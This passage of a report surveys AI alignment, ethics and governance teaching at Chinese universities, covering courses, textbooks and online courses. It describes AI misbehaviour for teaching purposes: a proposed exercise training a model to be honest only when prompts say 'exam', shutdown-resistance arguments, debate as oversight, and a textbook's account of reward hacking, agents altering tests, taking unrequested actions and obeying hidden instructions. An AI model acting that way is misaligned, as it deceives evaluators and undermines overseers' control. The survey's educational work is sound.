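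Each of the five sessions lasted 2 hours and 25 minutes, about 12 hours in total. Alignment made up a fifth of that time, if the lecture on it took place. This is uncertain because a shorter list on the same page gives the fifth lecture as "Alternatives to Transformers", which is about other designs for language models. Tsinghua's listing has only the shorter version, so students who relied on it would not have expected a lecture on alignment. BIMSA marks the videos and notes as public, so people elsewhere can use them.

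NYU Shanghai, which New York University runs with a Chinese partner, offers the most practical of these courses. In the slides for her first lecture, *Human-AI Alignment*, Shen Hua (2025) divides the 15-week course into two weeks on foundations, seven on methods and six on practice. She sees alignment as working in both directions, so students learn how people can adapt to AI as well as how to train AI to suit people. She also thinks alignment research involves people too little, because they mostly give feedback by rating and ranking answers.

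The assignments reflect this view. In the first, students align a language model using a dataset about human values. They can write better instructions for the model or train it further, and RLHF is optional. In the second, they build a web page that collects people's values and a system that adapts a model's answers to those values. A team building an AI tutor, for example, might ask users whether they want blunt or gentle feedback, then test whether the tutor adjusts its tone but still points out mistakes to users who chose "gentle".

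| Part of the mark | Share |
|---|---|
| Project, alone or in pairs | 50% |
| Two assignments | 20% |
| Presentation of a research paper | 20% |
| Participation | 10% |

Students in Shen Hua's course earn 70% of their marks by building or investigating something. The methods weeks cover how to collect data and how to train and evaluate a model, and the practice weeks include interpretability, benchmarks and audits. In the survey's terms, the course teaches both forward and backward alignment. A student could still complete the course without having run RLHF. Someone who attended only the BIMSA lectures would know the theory but might never have trained a model.

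### Deception, oversight and loss of control

Three topics distinguish a course on keeping capable systems under control from one on making chatbots more agreeable: a model may deceive the people who test it, it may do work that people can't check (the problem of scalable oversight), and people may lose the ability to correct or stop it. The table shows where each topic appears in the survey, the talks and the course descriptions.

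| Material | Deception | Scalable oversight | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking course description | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Peking survey | Yes | Yes, with several methods | Yes, including power-seeking |
| Yang's two talks | Not named in the summaries | Named | Extinction risk and human control |
| BIMSA outline | Not named | Named once, as ongoing research | Not named |
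| Shen Hua's course plan | Not named | Oversight is a possible project topic | Not named |

Yang's course may well cover more than its one-line description mentions. His group has worked on deception, and in 2025 its members published a survey of how AI systems mislead people. The BIMSA lectures had less time and probably spent only a few minutes on scalable oversight, which was one bullet point at the end of the last session.

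Deception is the topic that most changes how students should read the rest of the course. RLHF, Safe RLHF and the survey's cycle all rely on people seeing how the model really behaves. If a model behaves well because it is being observed, raters will reward it and testers will approve it. Students could demonstrate this by training a small model to give honest feedback when a prompt contains the word "exam" and to flatter otherwise. Classmates who tested it only with prompts containing that word would conclude that it was honest. The exercise resembles a backdoor attack, except that the class plays developers who fooled themselves.

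To study loss of control, students need some of the same knowledge, and they also need to understand why a system might avoid correction. Switching a model off makes it less able to achieve almost any goal, so it might resist being switched off. Yang's talk about extinction and human control could introduce this argument, and students could then debate how far it applies to current systems.

Scalable oversight has the most mathematics to offer. Suppose the AI tutor writes a proof of 1,200 lines, too long for a lecturer to check. In one method, debate, a second model tries to find an error. It says whether the mistake is in the first half or the second, the two models argue about that half, and they keep halving the disputed part. Eleven rounds are enough to reach a single line, because

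2¹¹ = 2,048, which is more than 1,200

and the lecturer only has to judge that line. This works if the second model can spot a real error and the first can't make a false line look true. It also needs a task that divides cleanly. A proof fails if one line fails, but an essay can have a weak argument even though every sentence in it is correct.

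## Courses on AI ethics and governance

In courses on AI ethics and governance, students examine what an AI system ought to do, who may decide this, and who is responsible for the harm if it goes wrong. Lecturers on alignment can mostly assume that somebody has already decided what the system should do. Philosophers, policy scholars and a few computer scientists teach the ethics and governance courses, mainly to graduate students or as electives.

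### Well-known scholars and a short course at Tsinghua

Two of China's best-known scholars of AI governance work at Tsinghua. Xue Lan is dean of both Schwarzman College, which offers a master's degree taught in English, and the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). According to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, he also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which wrote the official principles of 2019 and norms of 2021, and held senior posts at Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018. Liang Zheng is a professor at that school and vice dean of I-AIIG, according to Tsinghua University's *CGTN专访丨梁正:中国在人工智能监管领域的探索与实践* (2024). He still held the institute post in April 2026, according to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026).

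These posts don't show that either man teaches a course on AI. The clearest evidence of such teaching is Schwarzman College's listing for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which doesn't name a lecturer. The course covers surveillance, large models, brain-computer interfaces, driverless cars, military AI, arms control, the metaverse and digital humans. One of its aims is to prevent "potential and existential risks, both technically and socially". Students must give public presentations and take part in discussions.

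Schwarzman College's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (EGAI)* (2025) shows that in January 2025 the course was an elective in a series on industry frontiers. By September the college had moved it to the professional ethics group, where Schwarzman Scholars' *Professional Ethics* also lists it. If students must choose a course from that group, the move gave them a stronger reason to take this one.

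The policy school's students can also take the AI course. Tsinghua University's *Master of Public Administration in International Development and Governance Program* (2026), a brochure for a degree that trains up to 15 officials and managers from developing countries each year, lists it as one of 25 electives on Chinese development and global governance. It isn't listed as meeting the degree's professional ethics requirement, and none of the policy school's own courses in the brochure has AI in its title. The school may teach the subject in its several other degrees.

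The course number in the brochure ends in 1, which suggests that the course carries one credit, since the last digit of a Tsinghua course number usually matches the credits. One credit would mean about 16 class hours. If the lecturer divided them evenly among the eight listed subjects, each would get two hours, with no time left for the presentations.

### Zeng Yi at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences

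Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, leads a course with a very similar description, *Philosophy and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The School of Artificial Intelligence offers it to students from every department, mainly at master's and doctoral level. Students learn about the history, nature and future of AI, and must give public presentations and hold debates. The course introduction doesn't give dates, hours or weekly topics, so it is weak evidence that the course is running this year.

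In his message to students, Zeng complains that people in AI keep urging each other to run faster without being sure where they are going. He also wants students to consider how machines should treat people and how people should treat intelligent machines, including any that become conscious. These questions are much broader than the privacy and bias issues that take up most ethics lectures in general AI courses.

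Several sentences in the Schwarzman description match Zeng's almost word for word, including the invitation to "challenge current ideas and establish new efforts and frameworks". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Yi Zeng* lists him as a chief scientist at I-AIIG. He may well have designed the Tsinghua course and perhaps teaches it, but the matching sentences don't prove either.

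Zeng's own university posts are in two other schools, Future Technology and Humanities, according to the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab's *Yi Zeng*. He also gives guest lectures to students. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* describes one that the academy hosted on 5 November 2025 as part of a China studies series at Peking University.

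### Philosophy at Peking University

In 2025, Peking University funded the development of about 70 graduate courses, including one on AI ethics (人工智能伦理) from the philosophy department. Sebastian Sunday Grève, a German philosopher who joined the department in 2019, leads the course.

Sebastian Sunday Grève's faculty page at Peking University lists "AI ethics" and "Philosophy of AI" among his recent courses, which is better evidence of teaching than a grant to develop a course. Neither the page nor the grant list includes a syllabus. Grève works on mind, language, knowledge and Wittgenstein, and his Oxford doctorate was on the value of intuitive judgements as knowledge. He may ask students whether they should trust their first reaction to a strange case about a machine, but this is a guess based on his research.

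The department's interest in AI predates him. According to Peking University (2022), the Kant scholar Han Shuifa had taught a course called "Humanism during the Age of Artificial Intelligence", and courses on Kant and on John Rawls's theory of justice.

### Ethics courses inside computing departments

Tsinghua's two AI programmes with public course lists don't require an ethics course. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Li Chao, a specialist in computer architecture, developed his own, *Ethical Issues in Computer Science* (Li, 2022). He writes in the course slides that he studied some ethics and philosophy as an undergraduate, began developing the course in 2016 and took the university's training in teaching ethics. From 2020 he revised it with ideas and cases from more than ten books on ethics and the philosophy of technology. In the same term as these slides, he used similar ones to open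 a second course, *Computer Ethics* (Li, 2022), which combines trends in information science with basic questions about how humans understand themselves.

Li evidently took years to prepare. A department that wants to add ethics to its degree next autumn can't expect every engineer to do the same.

The Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen offers its computing students *Computational Ethics*, a bilingual spring elective worth 3 credits. The course gets more time than a typical general AI course.

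### A full syllabus from Shenzhen

SUSTech has also published the most detailed syllabus of any of these courses. SUSTech's *Challenge and Governance of Artificial Intelligence and Modern Technology* is a free elective in English, open to students with no background in the subject. It comes from the university's centre for higher education research, and has five modules:

| Module | Hours | A question for the class |
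|---|---|---|
| Challenges from the uses of AI | 6 | How has AI affected society, and how serious are the challenges? |
| The AI "arms race" between major powers | 8 | How should we understand competition between China and the US? |
| Banning military AI | 6 | Does military AI really violate the basic norms of international law? |
| Lessons from arms control | 6 | Which methods would be easier to apply to AI? |
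| Global governance and China's choice | 6 | How do different countries' proposals differ? |

The course has a broad title, but most of it is about international security. Two of the four readings are Chinese articles from 2020, one of them by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The other two are English articles, one on AI in military strategy and one on lessons from nuclear weapons for controlling military AI. The syllabus is undated. It can't be older than December 2020, when Fu's article appeared, and it includes nothing newer, which suggests that it was written well before ChatGPT.

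Chinese students can also take ethics courses from abroad. In 2023 NC State, a public university in North Carolina, advertised an online ethics course to students at its partner universities, including Nankai University in Tianjin. The course cost $450 and had ten two-hour sessions. The organisers published every topic, which makes it useful for comparison.

| Course | Students | Hours | Topics | Readings | Required work |
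|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzman College | Master's | Probably about 16 | Eight uses of AI and their governance; existential risk | Not stated | Presentations and discussion |
| University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | Mainly master's and doctoral | Not stated | History, nature and future of AI; ethics; existential risk | Not stated | Presentations and debates |
| Peking University, AI Ethics | Graduate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
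| SUSTech | Any, as an elective | 32 | Five modules, mostly on security | Four articles | Assignments 80%, attendance 20%; pass or fail |
| NC State | Undergraduates | 20 | Agency, ethical theory, privacy, justice, responsibility, autonomy, vehicles | Not stated | Project presentation |

The gaps make it hard to judge the courses' quality from the table, which would look the same even if Grève's course were the most demanding of the five.

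### Four ways of asking about AI

The University of Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland system, says its reading list is arranged under applied philosophy questions such as "Do Humans Have Ethical Responsibilities Toward AIs?" To answer this one, a student has to say what makes anything deserve moral concern, perhaps the ability to suffer, and then decide whether a machine could have it. Many first attempts fail because the same answer also has to work for animals and newborn babies.

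Chinese traditions offer different starting points. Zeng tells his students that AI ethics should be about how to build a "harmony Human-Machine society", not only how machines can serve people better. He doesn't cite Confucius, but harmony (和) is a central Confucian ideal. The *Zuozhuan*, an ancient chronicle that became part of the Confucian canon, distinguishes harmony from agreement. In it, a duke boasts that one of his ministers is in harmony with him, and the statesman Yan Ying replies that the man merely agrees with whatever the duke says. Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup in which different ingredients correct each other, and says nobody would eat a soup made by adding water to water.

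Yan Ying argued that a good adviser supplies what the other person's judgement lacks. His argument is especially well suited to teaching the case of the AI tutor that flatters its students, because the tutor fails to do this even if every student is happy with it.

The Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* raises a different worry. A gardener who waters his plants from a jar refuses a machine that would save him many trips, because he thinks people who rely on machines come to think like machines. Students could debate whether this applies to someone who uses a chatbot for every first draft. Better alignment wouldn't answer the gardener's objection, because it doesn't depend on how well the machine works.

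It is unclear how many lecturers on AI ethics use such texts. The SUSTech readings include none, and Peking University funded separate courses on Confucian philosophy and AI ethics, led by different people. Grève and Han both work mainly on Western philosophers.

In a policy and law class, students start from existing rules. For example, to answer SUSTech's question about whether military AI really violates international law, they have to find the rule and then decide which uses break it. A missile defence system that fires at incoming rockets raises different legal problems from a drone that chooses which people to kill, so a one-word answer is bound to be poor.

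International governance adds the problem that no government can force the others to comply. SUSTech's third module is titled "Is a total ban on the militarization of artificial intelligence feasible?" Students might think a ban would be good and still answer no, because inspectors can't check a drone's software as easily as they can count missiles. The fourth module covers self-restraint, a balance of attack and defence, and treaties, which states have used to limit earlier arms races.

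### A driverless taxi hits a cyclist

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist on a wet night and breaks her leg. The company had updated the software a week earlier. In tests, the update reduced accidents overall but made the car slower to recognise cyclists in rain capes. An employee in a control room was supervising three taxis at once and had two seconds to react.

A philosophy class would probably begin with blame. On a common view, people deserve blame only if they had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. The employee had almost no control. The engineers knew about the rain capes but didn't decide to release the update. The manager who did decide saw only the overall accident rate. If all three excuses hold, nobody is to blame for a serious injury, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

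Two articles on HKU's list would give the class differing views to debate. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps, which concern who deserves blame, who owes the victim an explanation, who must account to the public, and who had a duty to prevent the harm. The company could close the explanation gap by explaining the accident to the cyclist, even if the blame gap remained. Peter Königs doubts that the gaps are as common or as worrying as others think. A student who agreed with him might argue that the manager could have asked for the figures on cyclists and is therefore to blame.

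A Confucian reading would focus on how the employee's job was designed. Confucius thought that good government begins with the rectification of names (正名), which means making sure that people and offices live up to their titles. If the company calls the employee a safety supervisor but gives her three cars to supervise and two seconds to react, she can't do the job her title describes. The fault lies with whoever created the job, and it existed before the accident.

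A governance class would focus more on future accidents than on this one. Its students would ask who pays the hospital bill this week, who keeps the car's data so that the company can't alter it, and who decides whether the other taxis may keep running. They would also work out how a compensation rule changes the company's behavior.

Suppose a better sensor costs 2,000 yuan a year for each of the company's 1,000 taxis and would prevent three accidents a year, each causing 800,000 yuan of harm. The sensors cost

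1,000 × 2,000 = 2,000,000 yuan

and prevent harm worth

3 × 800,000 = 2,400,000 yuan

The liability rule alone determines whether the company has a financial reason to buy the sensors. If it must pay for every accident, buying them saves it money. If victims have to prove that the software was defective and only half succeed, the sensors save the company just 1.2 million yuan, which is less than they cost.

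Each class misses something. The calculation can't show whether it was fair to make most people safer by making cyclists in rain capes less safe, and a company that paid promptly might never have to consider that question. The philosophers might not agree on who was to blame before the cyclist's savings ran out. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) criticises AI ethics education for dividing the subject between disciplines in this way, and proposes a course that combines regulation, ethics and practice. One of its seven authors works at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing, but the paper describes a course design and isn't evidence that a Chinese university teaches it.

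### Catastrophe, weapons, surveillance and criticism

Catastrophic risk is better established in these courses than in the rest of the curriculum. The stated aims of both Zeng's course and the one at Schwarzman include it, and the college's Chinese description from January 2025 refers specifically to risks to the survival of human society. Zeng also works on the subject outside the classroom. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 that proposed international emergency procedures, including halting the deployment of a dangerous model. AI Safety in China notes that the conference's official summaries hardly mentioned AI, so the experts may take these risks more seriously than the politicians do.

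In July 2026 the philosopher Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published a report on the changing risks of superintelligence and how ethics should respond, with advisers from Renmin University, Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong and elsewhere. The report is not a course, though some of its content will presumably reach their students. SUSTech's published modules, by contrast, don't cover AI escaping human control.

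Military AI is easier to find. The SUSTech course spends 12 of its 32 hours on a possible ban on military AI and on arms control, in addition to the eight hours on rivalry between major powers. The wording of the questions leans against a ban. Students consider what narratives its supporters use, whether military AI "really" breaks international law, and why the proposal has met difficulties. A lecturer could balance this by asking what narratives governments use to defend such weapons. Students could also compare their answers with China's official position. AI Safety in China reports that a November 2025 government white paper calls for keeping weapons under human control.

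Schwarzman College, which admits up to 200 students a year from around the world, puts surveillance first in its English list of subjects. The Chinese description in the January listing left out the whole list. It may simply have been shortened, since driverless cars disappeared along with surveillance and defence. Neither version indicates whether students discuss cameras run by the Chinese police, cameras run by an American company, or surveillance in general. No module title or question at SUSTech mentions surveillance.

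None of the course descriptions lists criticism of Chinese policy as a topic. Lecturers' public statements give some idea of the usual tone. In a 2025 article, outlined in a Tsinghua summary, Liang Zheng warns of deepfakes, fraud and autonomous weapons. He presents China's approach as a more open, fair and effective path for the world, without giving the case against it.

Scholars can criticise the system in print, though. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls China's AI rules fragmented and insufficient, with weak enforcement and unclear lines of authority, according to AI Safety in China. He wants a comprehensive AI law that would, among other things, stop AI from improperly expanding the power of public bodies as well as companies. He also wants the State Council to be able to suspend AI projects that pose extreme risks, under strict conditions to prevent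 abuse.

A law lecturer could safely assign Zhou's essay and ask students to attack or defend it, because it criticises the state's AI regulation as too loose and disorganised, and its main remedy gives the central government more power. It would be much riskier to assign an essay arguing that the state should stop requiring chatbots to avoid political subjects, even in a course that encourages students to challenge current ideas.

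## Chinese-language textbooks and online courses

A textbook has to pass a review before students see it, whereas a lecturer can add an article to a reading list fairly easily. Textbooks therefore show which parts of AI safety Chinese academics regard as established. A graduate textbook from Fudan University is mostly about attacks on models, and a language-processing book from Northeastern University in Shenyang has a chapter on alignment. One of the fullest accounts of misbehaving AI agents is in a free textbook, written by an AI model, that Shanghai Jiao Tong University put online in September 2026.

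### From author to classroom

China's Ministry of Education, the provinces and the universities each draw up plans for textbooks, commissioning some and selecting others from existing ones. Under the ministry's 2019 rules, most universities should mainly choose existing textbooks, while the strongest should also write new ones. An academic can also write a textbook alone.

A computer scientist who wanted to publish a textbook on alignment would go through four stages:

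1. The Party organisation at her workplace approves her as an author, and the university posts her name. She normally needs a senior academic title and long experience, though the ministry allows some leeway in new fields.
2. The publisher checks the manuscript for political problems, mostly with outside experts.
3. The publisher or her university organises a blind review by specialists and practising teachers. They judge both politics and scholarship, and the book passes, fails or has to come back after changes.
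4. Each university that might use the book has its own experts read it. A meeting then decides, and the university posts the result for objections.

Reviewers may use a simpler procedure for natural science books, and a university's Party committee concentrates its political checks on the humanities and social sciences. A chapter on value alignment could therefore face less scrutiny in a machine-learning textbook than in one on AI ethics. A collection of essays would be even harder to get approved, because editors must replace any text whose author is highly controversial.

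Provinces and universities add more detailed rules. Shanghai issued its own implementing rules in December 2021. Under Shanghai Jiao Tong University's 2022 rules, the Party secretary of each school is chiefly responsible for its textbooks, which in the computer science school include a book on backdoor attacks.

The ministry's rules also guide how universities manage lecture notes and digital texts that serve as textbooks, so lecturers can't completely avoid the system by using notes. At China Pharmaceutical University, notes compiled from foreign teaching materials count as a foreign textbook and come under separate rules. Much of the research on alignment is in English, so a similar rule elsewhere could apply to a course pack of a few translated papers.

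### What "planned" means

A national planned textbook (国家级规划教材) has gone through a further selection by the Chinese Ministry of Education. For the 2021–2025 plan, the ministry aimed to commission about 1,000 books and select about 5,000 more from those undergraduates already used. It wanted new core textbooks in computing, among other subjects.

The "planned textbook" label helps sales because universities are supposed to give these textbooks priority. The ministry also wanted to count the use of good textbooks when it evaluates universities. Publishers have evidently noticed the label's value, since the 2019 rules forbid them to print it on a cover without making clear whose plan it refers to.

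The label is fairly common, with 9,716 titles listed in the Chinese Ministry of Education's 2006 plan. It is also weak evidence that a book is current. In 2014 the ministry was still choosing among books published between 2010 and 2012. The latest scheme generally accepts books newly issued, revised or reprinted since December 2022, so an old text could qualify after a reprint.

A publisher can use the current label until the end of 2030. Authors should revise their books at least every four to five years. A book can lose the label if they don't, or if a lead author is guilty of academic misconduct or has ideological problems. A textbook published in 2025 could still go unrevised until 2030 without breaking the rule.

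### Security, ethics and general AI

The Fudan book best suits the courses in cyberspace security degrees. The 304-page Chinese edition appeared in March 2024, according to the bookselling site AbeBooks (2024). The English edition, Jiang, Ma and Wu's *Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Safety* (2025), is for graduate students in computing and AI. Seven of its 11 chapters cover attacks and defences: two on data, two on adversarial examples, two on backdoors and one on copying models. *Anquan* can be translated as either "safety" or "security", and the English edition uses "Safety" in its title but "Security" in nine of its chapter titles.

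Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity scientist often called the father of China's Great Firewall, published 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) in 2020, according to the references in a later book with the same title. *AI Security*, a chapter he co-wrote with Gu, Wang and others, shows his general approach more clearly. It divides an AI system into parts (data, framework, algorithm, model and operation) and attributes security problems to weaknesses in any of them. An AI tutor that flatters students could just about fit this definition, as a fault in the data, although no attacker is involved.

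The 2020 book *人工智能的伦理和治理* (The Ethics and Governance of AI) begins with autonomy. It argues that AI differs from earlier tools because it is already deeply involved in human decisions, and that this creates short-term and long-term ethical problems. The AI ethics website of the University of Science and Technology of China recommends another textbook, *人工智能伦理导引* (An Introduction to AI Ethics). This is probably the one edited by Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the university, since the site also recommends three of his articles. The site's reading list includes a 2021 paper by Gu Tianlong and a colleague on how to design machines that make moral choices.

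Textbooks for general AI courses often focus on using the technology. Gou Jin and Ying Hui's *人工智能导论* (2025) has 11 chapters, including one on WPS AI, an assistant for office documents. The publisher's summary also mentions uses of the Chinese model DeepSeek, but not ethics or safety.

*数字素养通识教程（第2版）* (2026), a digital literacy textbook on a Xiamen University laboratory's website, covers computer security in its first chapter. The section on threats and protection starts on page 18 and the next section starts on page 19, so it is about a page long, compared with about three pages on electricity supply.

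| Book | Intended reader | Starting point | Most relevant contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, 2024; English edition 2025 | Graduate students | Data and models are the core of AI, and both need protection | Seven of 11 chapters on attacks and defences; no chapter title names alignment, agents or loss of control |
| *人工智能的伦理和治理*, 2020 | Readers in law and policy | AI takes part in human decisions | Short-term and long-term ethical problems |
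| Xiao and Zhu, 2025 | Students of language processing | A model's output should match human expectations | One chapter on alignment |
| Gou and Ying, Tsinghua University Press, 2025 | Beginners in any major | AI is a set of tools to understand and use | No ethics or safety chapter in the summary |
| *数字素养通识教程（第2版）*, 2026 | Students in any major | Digital skills | About one page on computer security |
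| *Hello, AI*, Shanghai Jiao Tong, 2026 | Anyone | AI does tasks that normally need human intelligence | About two pages on alignment, 16 on how agents work and fail, and an 11-page practical topic on training a model |

Loss of control (失控) is a difficult subject for textbooks because the term is ambiguous. *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, notes that the term had no established definition in Chinese writing about AI. The glossary distinguishes between a system that stops working according to its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to direct it. A chatbot that produces gibberish is out of control in the first sense, but anyone can still switch it off. A textbook that used 失控 without specifying the meaning would confuse students about how serious the problem is.

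### Learning from example answers

Xiao and Zhu (2025) wrote the alignment chapter of *Natural Language Processing* in English, although both work in Shenyang. They offer the book free online.

In older work on translation, alignment (对齐) meant matching the words of a Chinese sentence with those of its English version. A week on 对齐 in a language-processing syllabus could therefore be about translation rather than AI safety.

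When discussing large language models, Xiao and Zhu use "alignment" to mean making a model's output match what people expect. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to "Summarise this article" by continuing the article. They describe three remedies: training the model on example answers, training it with a reward model as in RLHF, or adjusting its behaviour while it is in use, for example with better instructions.

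They explain the first, supervised fine-tuning, in most detail. Let x be the request and y the example answer, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training raises the probability of the whole answer:

log Pr(y | x) = Σ log Pr(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each token's probability depends on the request and the tokens before it. If an AI tutor's example answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43.

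The program reads the request and the answer as one sequence, but it sets the loss on the request to zero. If the request contains a student's weak essay, counting its loss would also train the tutor to write weak essays. The program can likewise process all the turns of a conversation in one run, as long as it counts the loss only on the model's replies.

Xiao and Zhu acknowledge that good examples take a lot of work to write, that large models are expensive to train, and that too much fine-tuning can make a model lose what it learned earlier. They also argue that no amount of training text could make alignment unnecessary, because no collection of text could cover every task or represent everyone's preferences.

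Their account of fine-tuning uses worked examples instead of problems. The examples include sorting spam, extracting figures from a company report and talking with a health assistant. A lecturer could easily turn these into an exercise by having students write ten example answers for an AI tutor, swap them with a classmate, and list the habits a model would copy from them. Students who had praised every essay would see that a model can learn flattery from example answers, even before anyone trains a reward model.

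The definition of alignment is narrower than the one in Peking University's survey because it concerns only a model's output. That definition is adequate for a chapter on training methods, but a course that used only it would have little reason to discuss deception.

### A textbook by an AI model

*Hello, AI* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University's "AI + Education" platform (上海交通大学 AI+教育平台), is an introduction for readers who can't program. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the American company Anthropic, wrote the text on 2 September 2026. Zhu Yanmin, a computer science professor, approved it and teaches the accompanying 2-credit course. The course is part of a short AI programme in the School of Education, and the first students, in spring 2026, were schoolteachers.

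The book is strongest on what happens when a model learns to satisfy a score. The chapter on training explains reward hacking through RLHF. If raters happen to prefer longer answers or ones that open with "Of course!", the model learns to write that way without becoming more useful. Three chapters later, the book gives a practical example in which a coding agent has to make a failing test pass, and the easiest way is to change the test. The book advises users to forbid this in their instructions and to look at the test files first when they check the agent's work.

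It also prints a short log of an agent repairing a web page. The agent searches the code, finds the fault, edits the file and tests the page in a browser. It then removes some duplicate entries that nobody had mentioned. The book notes that such extras can be a pleasant surprise or an overstep, depending on what the user allowed. Students without a technical background could have a good debate about this example.

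The self-test questions vary in difficulty. In one, students name the earlier idea that explains the altered test and say how to prevent it, which a careful reader can do from memory. Another takes more judgement. A user's AI model has read an 80-page contract and found no penalty clause, and students must say what the user should do next. They have to remember that models can overlook the middle of a long document, then decide how to check. The book includes the answers, which helps people who study alone but makes the questions poor homework.

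The book's conclusion about agents is too reassuring. It lists seven common failures, including altering tests, taking unrequested actions and obeying instructions hidden in files, and attributes them all to the surrounding software, the user's instructions and the agent's permissions. But it has just described altering tests as reward hacking, which begins in training. Although stricter permissions can stop an agent from editing a test, they don't change what it learned to aim for.

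The passage on whose preferences a model follows also leaves out governments, although Chinese developers have to train their models to meet official requirements. It does discuss the raters' cultures and values, and it says a few companies make choices that affect hundreds of millions of users. The book's main example of a coding agent is Claude Code, which comes from the same company as the book's author. A lecturer could balance this by demonstrating an agent from another company.

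### Online courses that universities share

A university with nobody to teach AI can use an online course from another university or a company. Students can find such courses on the ministry's national platform, iCourse, and XuetangX, which grew out of Tsinghua. The platforms often display enrolment, which counts everyone who signs up, including people who never watch a lecture. Some universities, including Nanjing Medical University, give students credit for these courses.

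The education company 超星尔雅 (Chaoxing Erya) offers a general AI course called 动手学AI (Hands-on AI) with Alibaba Cloud and a teaching partnership of universities in eastern China. The company calls it a public-benefit course (公益课程). Graduate students at South China University of Technology can choose a version for science and engineering, for social sciences, or for humanities and arts. The student guide includes no promise of credit. It also contains a leftover link to what seems to be Sun Yat-sen University's graduate school, which suggests that students there have access too.

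Only the last of the course's 12 chapters, on ethical challenges and governance, has ethics in its title. The same is true of Jiangsu's 12 broadcasts. The tenth chapter, "Harnessing AI", is about agents. It could cover permissions and hidden instructions, but the title suggests that students mainly learn how to use agents.

The 12 lecturers are far better known than those a small university could hope to hire. They include Zhou Zhihua and Shen Furao from Nanjing University, Alibaba Cloud's head of marketing, and Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan who would be an obvious choice for the ethics chapter. Alibaba Cloud also gives students vouchers for the computing power they need in the practical exercises, so universities without suitable computers can run them. The vouchers also introduce many future engineers to Alibaba's products.

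超星尔雅 credits Alibaba Cloud with supporting general AI courses at more than 300 universities, but that figure covers all of Alibaba's support, not only this course. A shared course also can't easily adapt to a particular class. If students wanted to discuss an AI system on their own campus, someone there would still have to lead the discussion.

### How the books have aged

Up-to-date teaching materials should cover agents, reward hacking and recent accidents. Some of these are too recent for the older books to include. One chapter of an e-book titled *人工智能安全*, probably Fang's, has 149 references, the latest of them accessed in March 2020. Students can still learn from it how researchers thought about AI before ChatGPT, but they need something newer to understand chatbots.

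The Fudan book is a better choice. The mathematics of adversarial examples hasn't changed since 2024, and a student who understands backdoors in image classifiers can apply much of that knowledge to language models. But the Chinese and English editions both have 11 chapters, and the English contents list none on language models or agents, so a lecturer would have to add that material.

Books about particular products probably become outdated fastest. The general AI textbook by Gou and Ying was up to date on DeepSeek when it came out in July 2025, but a chapter on using WPS AI may be wrong as soon as the company redesigns the software.

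*Hello, AI* covers agents and reward hacking well. It also describes the craze for personal agents in early 2026, including malicious plugins and agents that owners had left on the open internet without a password. But its three chapters on false output and agents don't mention the break-ins made public in July 2026, in which AI agents entered real systems without permission. The book probably omits them because the model's training data ended in June. They were the year's best example of the book's subject, and the professor who approved the book could have added a paragraph about them before it appeared in September.

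Online course material is not always kept up to date. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Ji Xiaoyu's slides on AI security at Zhejiang University have the same outline and open with the same two examples, which come from a 2018 paper and a 2015 news report.

Fast updates cause other problems. The last chapter of *Hello, AI* begins by referring to the previous eleven chapters, but there are thirteen. The mistake is harmless and probably dates from a shorter version, but it suggests that nobody read the whole book closely after the last changes. The PDF is dated four days after the model wrote the text, which left little time to check some 200 pages. A committee that has to read a textbook from cover to cover should notice such mistakes, and might also notice a mistaken claim about safety.

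The approval rules make it hard to combine the advantages of both. A digital textbook can become a national planned textbook only if it has a book number and is hosted on a platform its publisher controls. Authors must also submit revisions for review before publishing them. Even a link carries a small risk, because universities must stop using a textbook if the content it links to causes serious harm. A cautious publisher might therefore avoid printing a link to a web page that changes every month.

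*Hello, AI* explains principles in its main text, which should last for several years, and keeps facts that will go out of date on a separate web page called "Now" (此刻), where they are dated individually. This is a sensible solution that printed books could copy. A security lecturer could similarly use the Fudan book for attacks and defences, then spend the last week on an incident report published that term. With no approved summary to memorise, students would have to work out for themselves what the developers had missed.

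## Reading groups and courses run by nonprofits

A reading group can discuss an incident report the week it comes out, without waiting for a publisher or a textbook committee. It needs a room, an article and someone willing to lead the discussion. But students earn no credits, and the group may disappear when its organiser leaves. One of the few programmes at a mainland university with published results had 12 participants in its last term. It stopped after its founder had trouble getting official approval.

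### Lectures, seminars and a few reading groups

Concordia AI (安远AI), the Beijing social enterprise behind the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, works on this more openly than most. In *AI Safety in China #1*, the organisation lists support for AI safety communities in China among its activities, along with expert advice and international cooperation, and says that no government or political group funds it. Its leaders have ties inside and outside the mainland. According to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the founder, Brian Tse, graduated from the University of Hong Kong, and Kwan Yee Ng, then senior programme manager, has degrees from the London School of Economics and Peking University.

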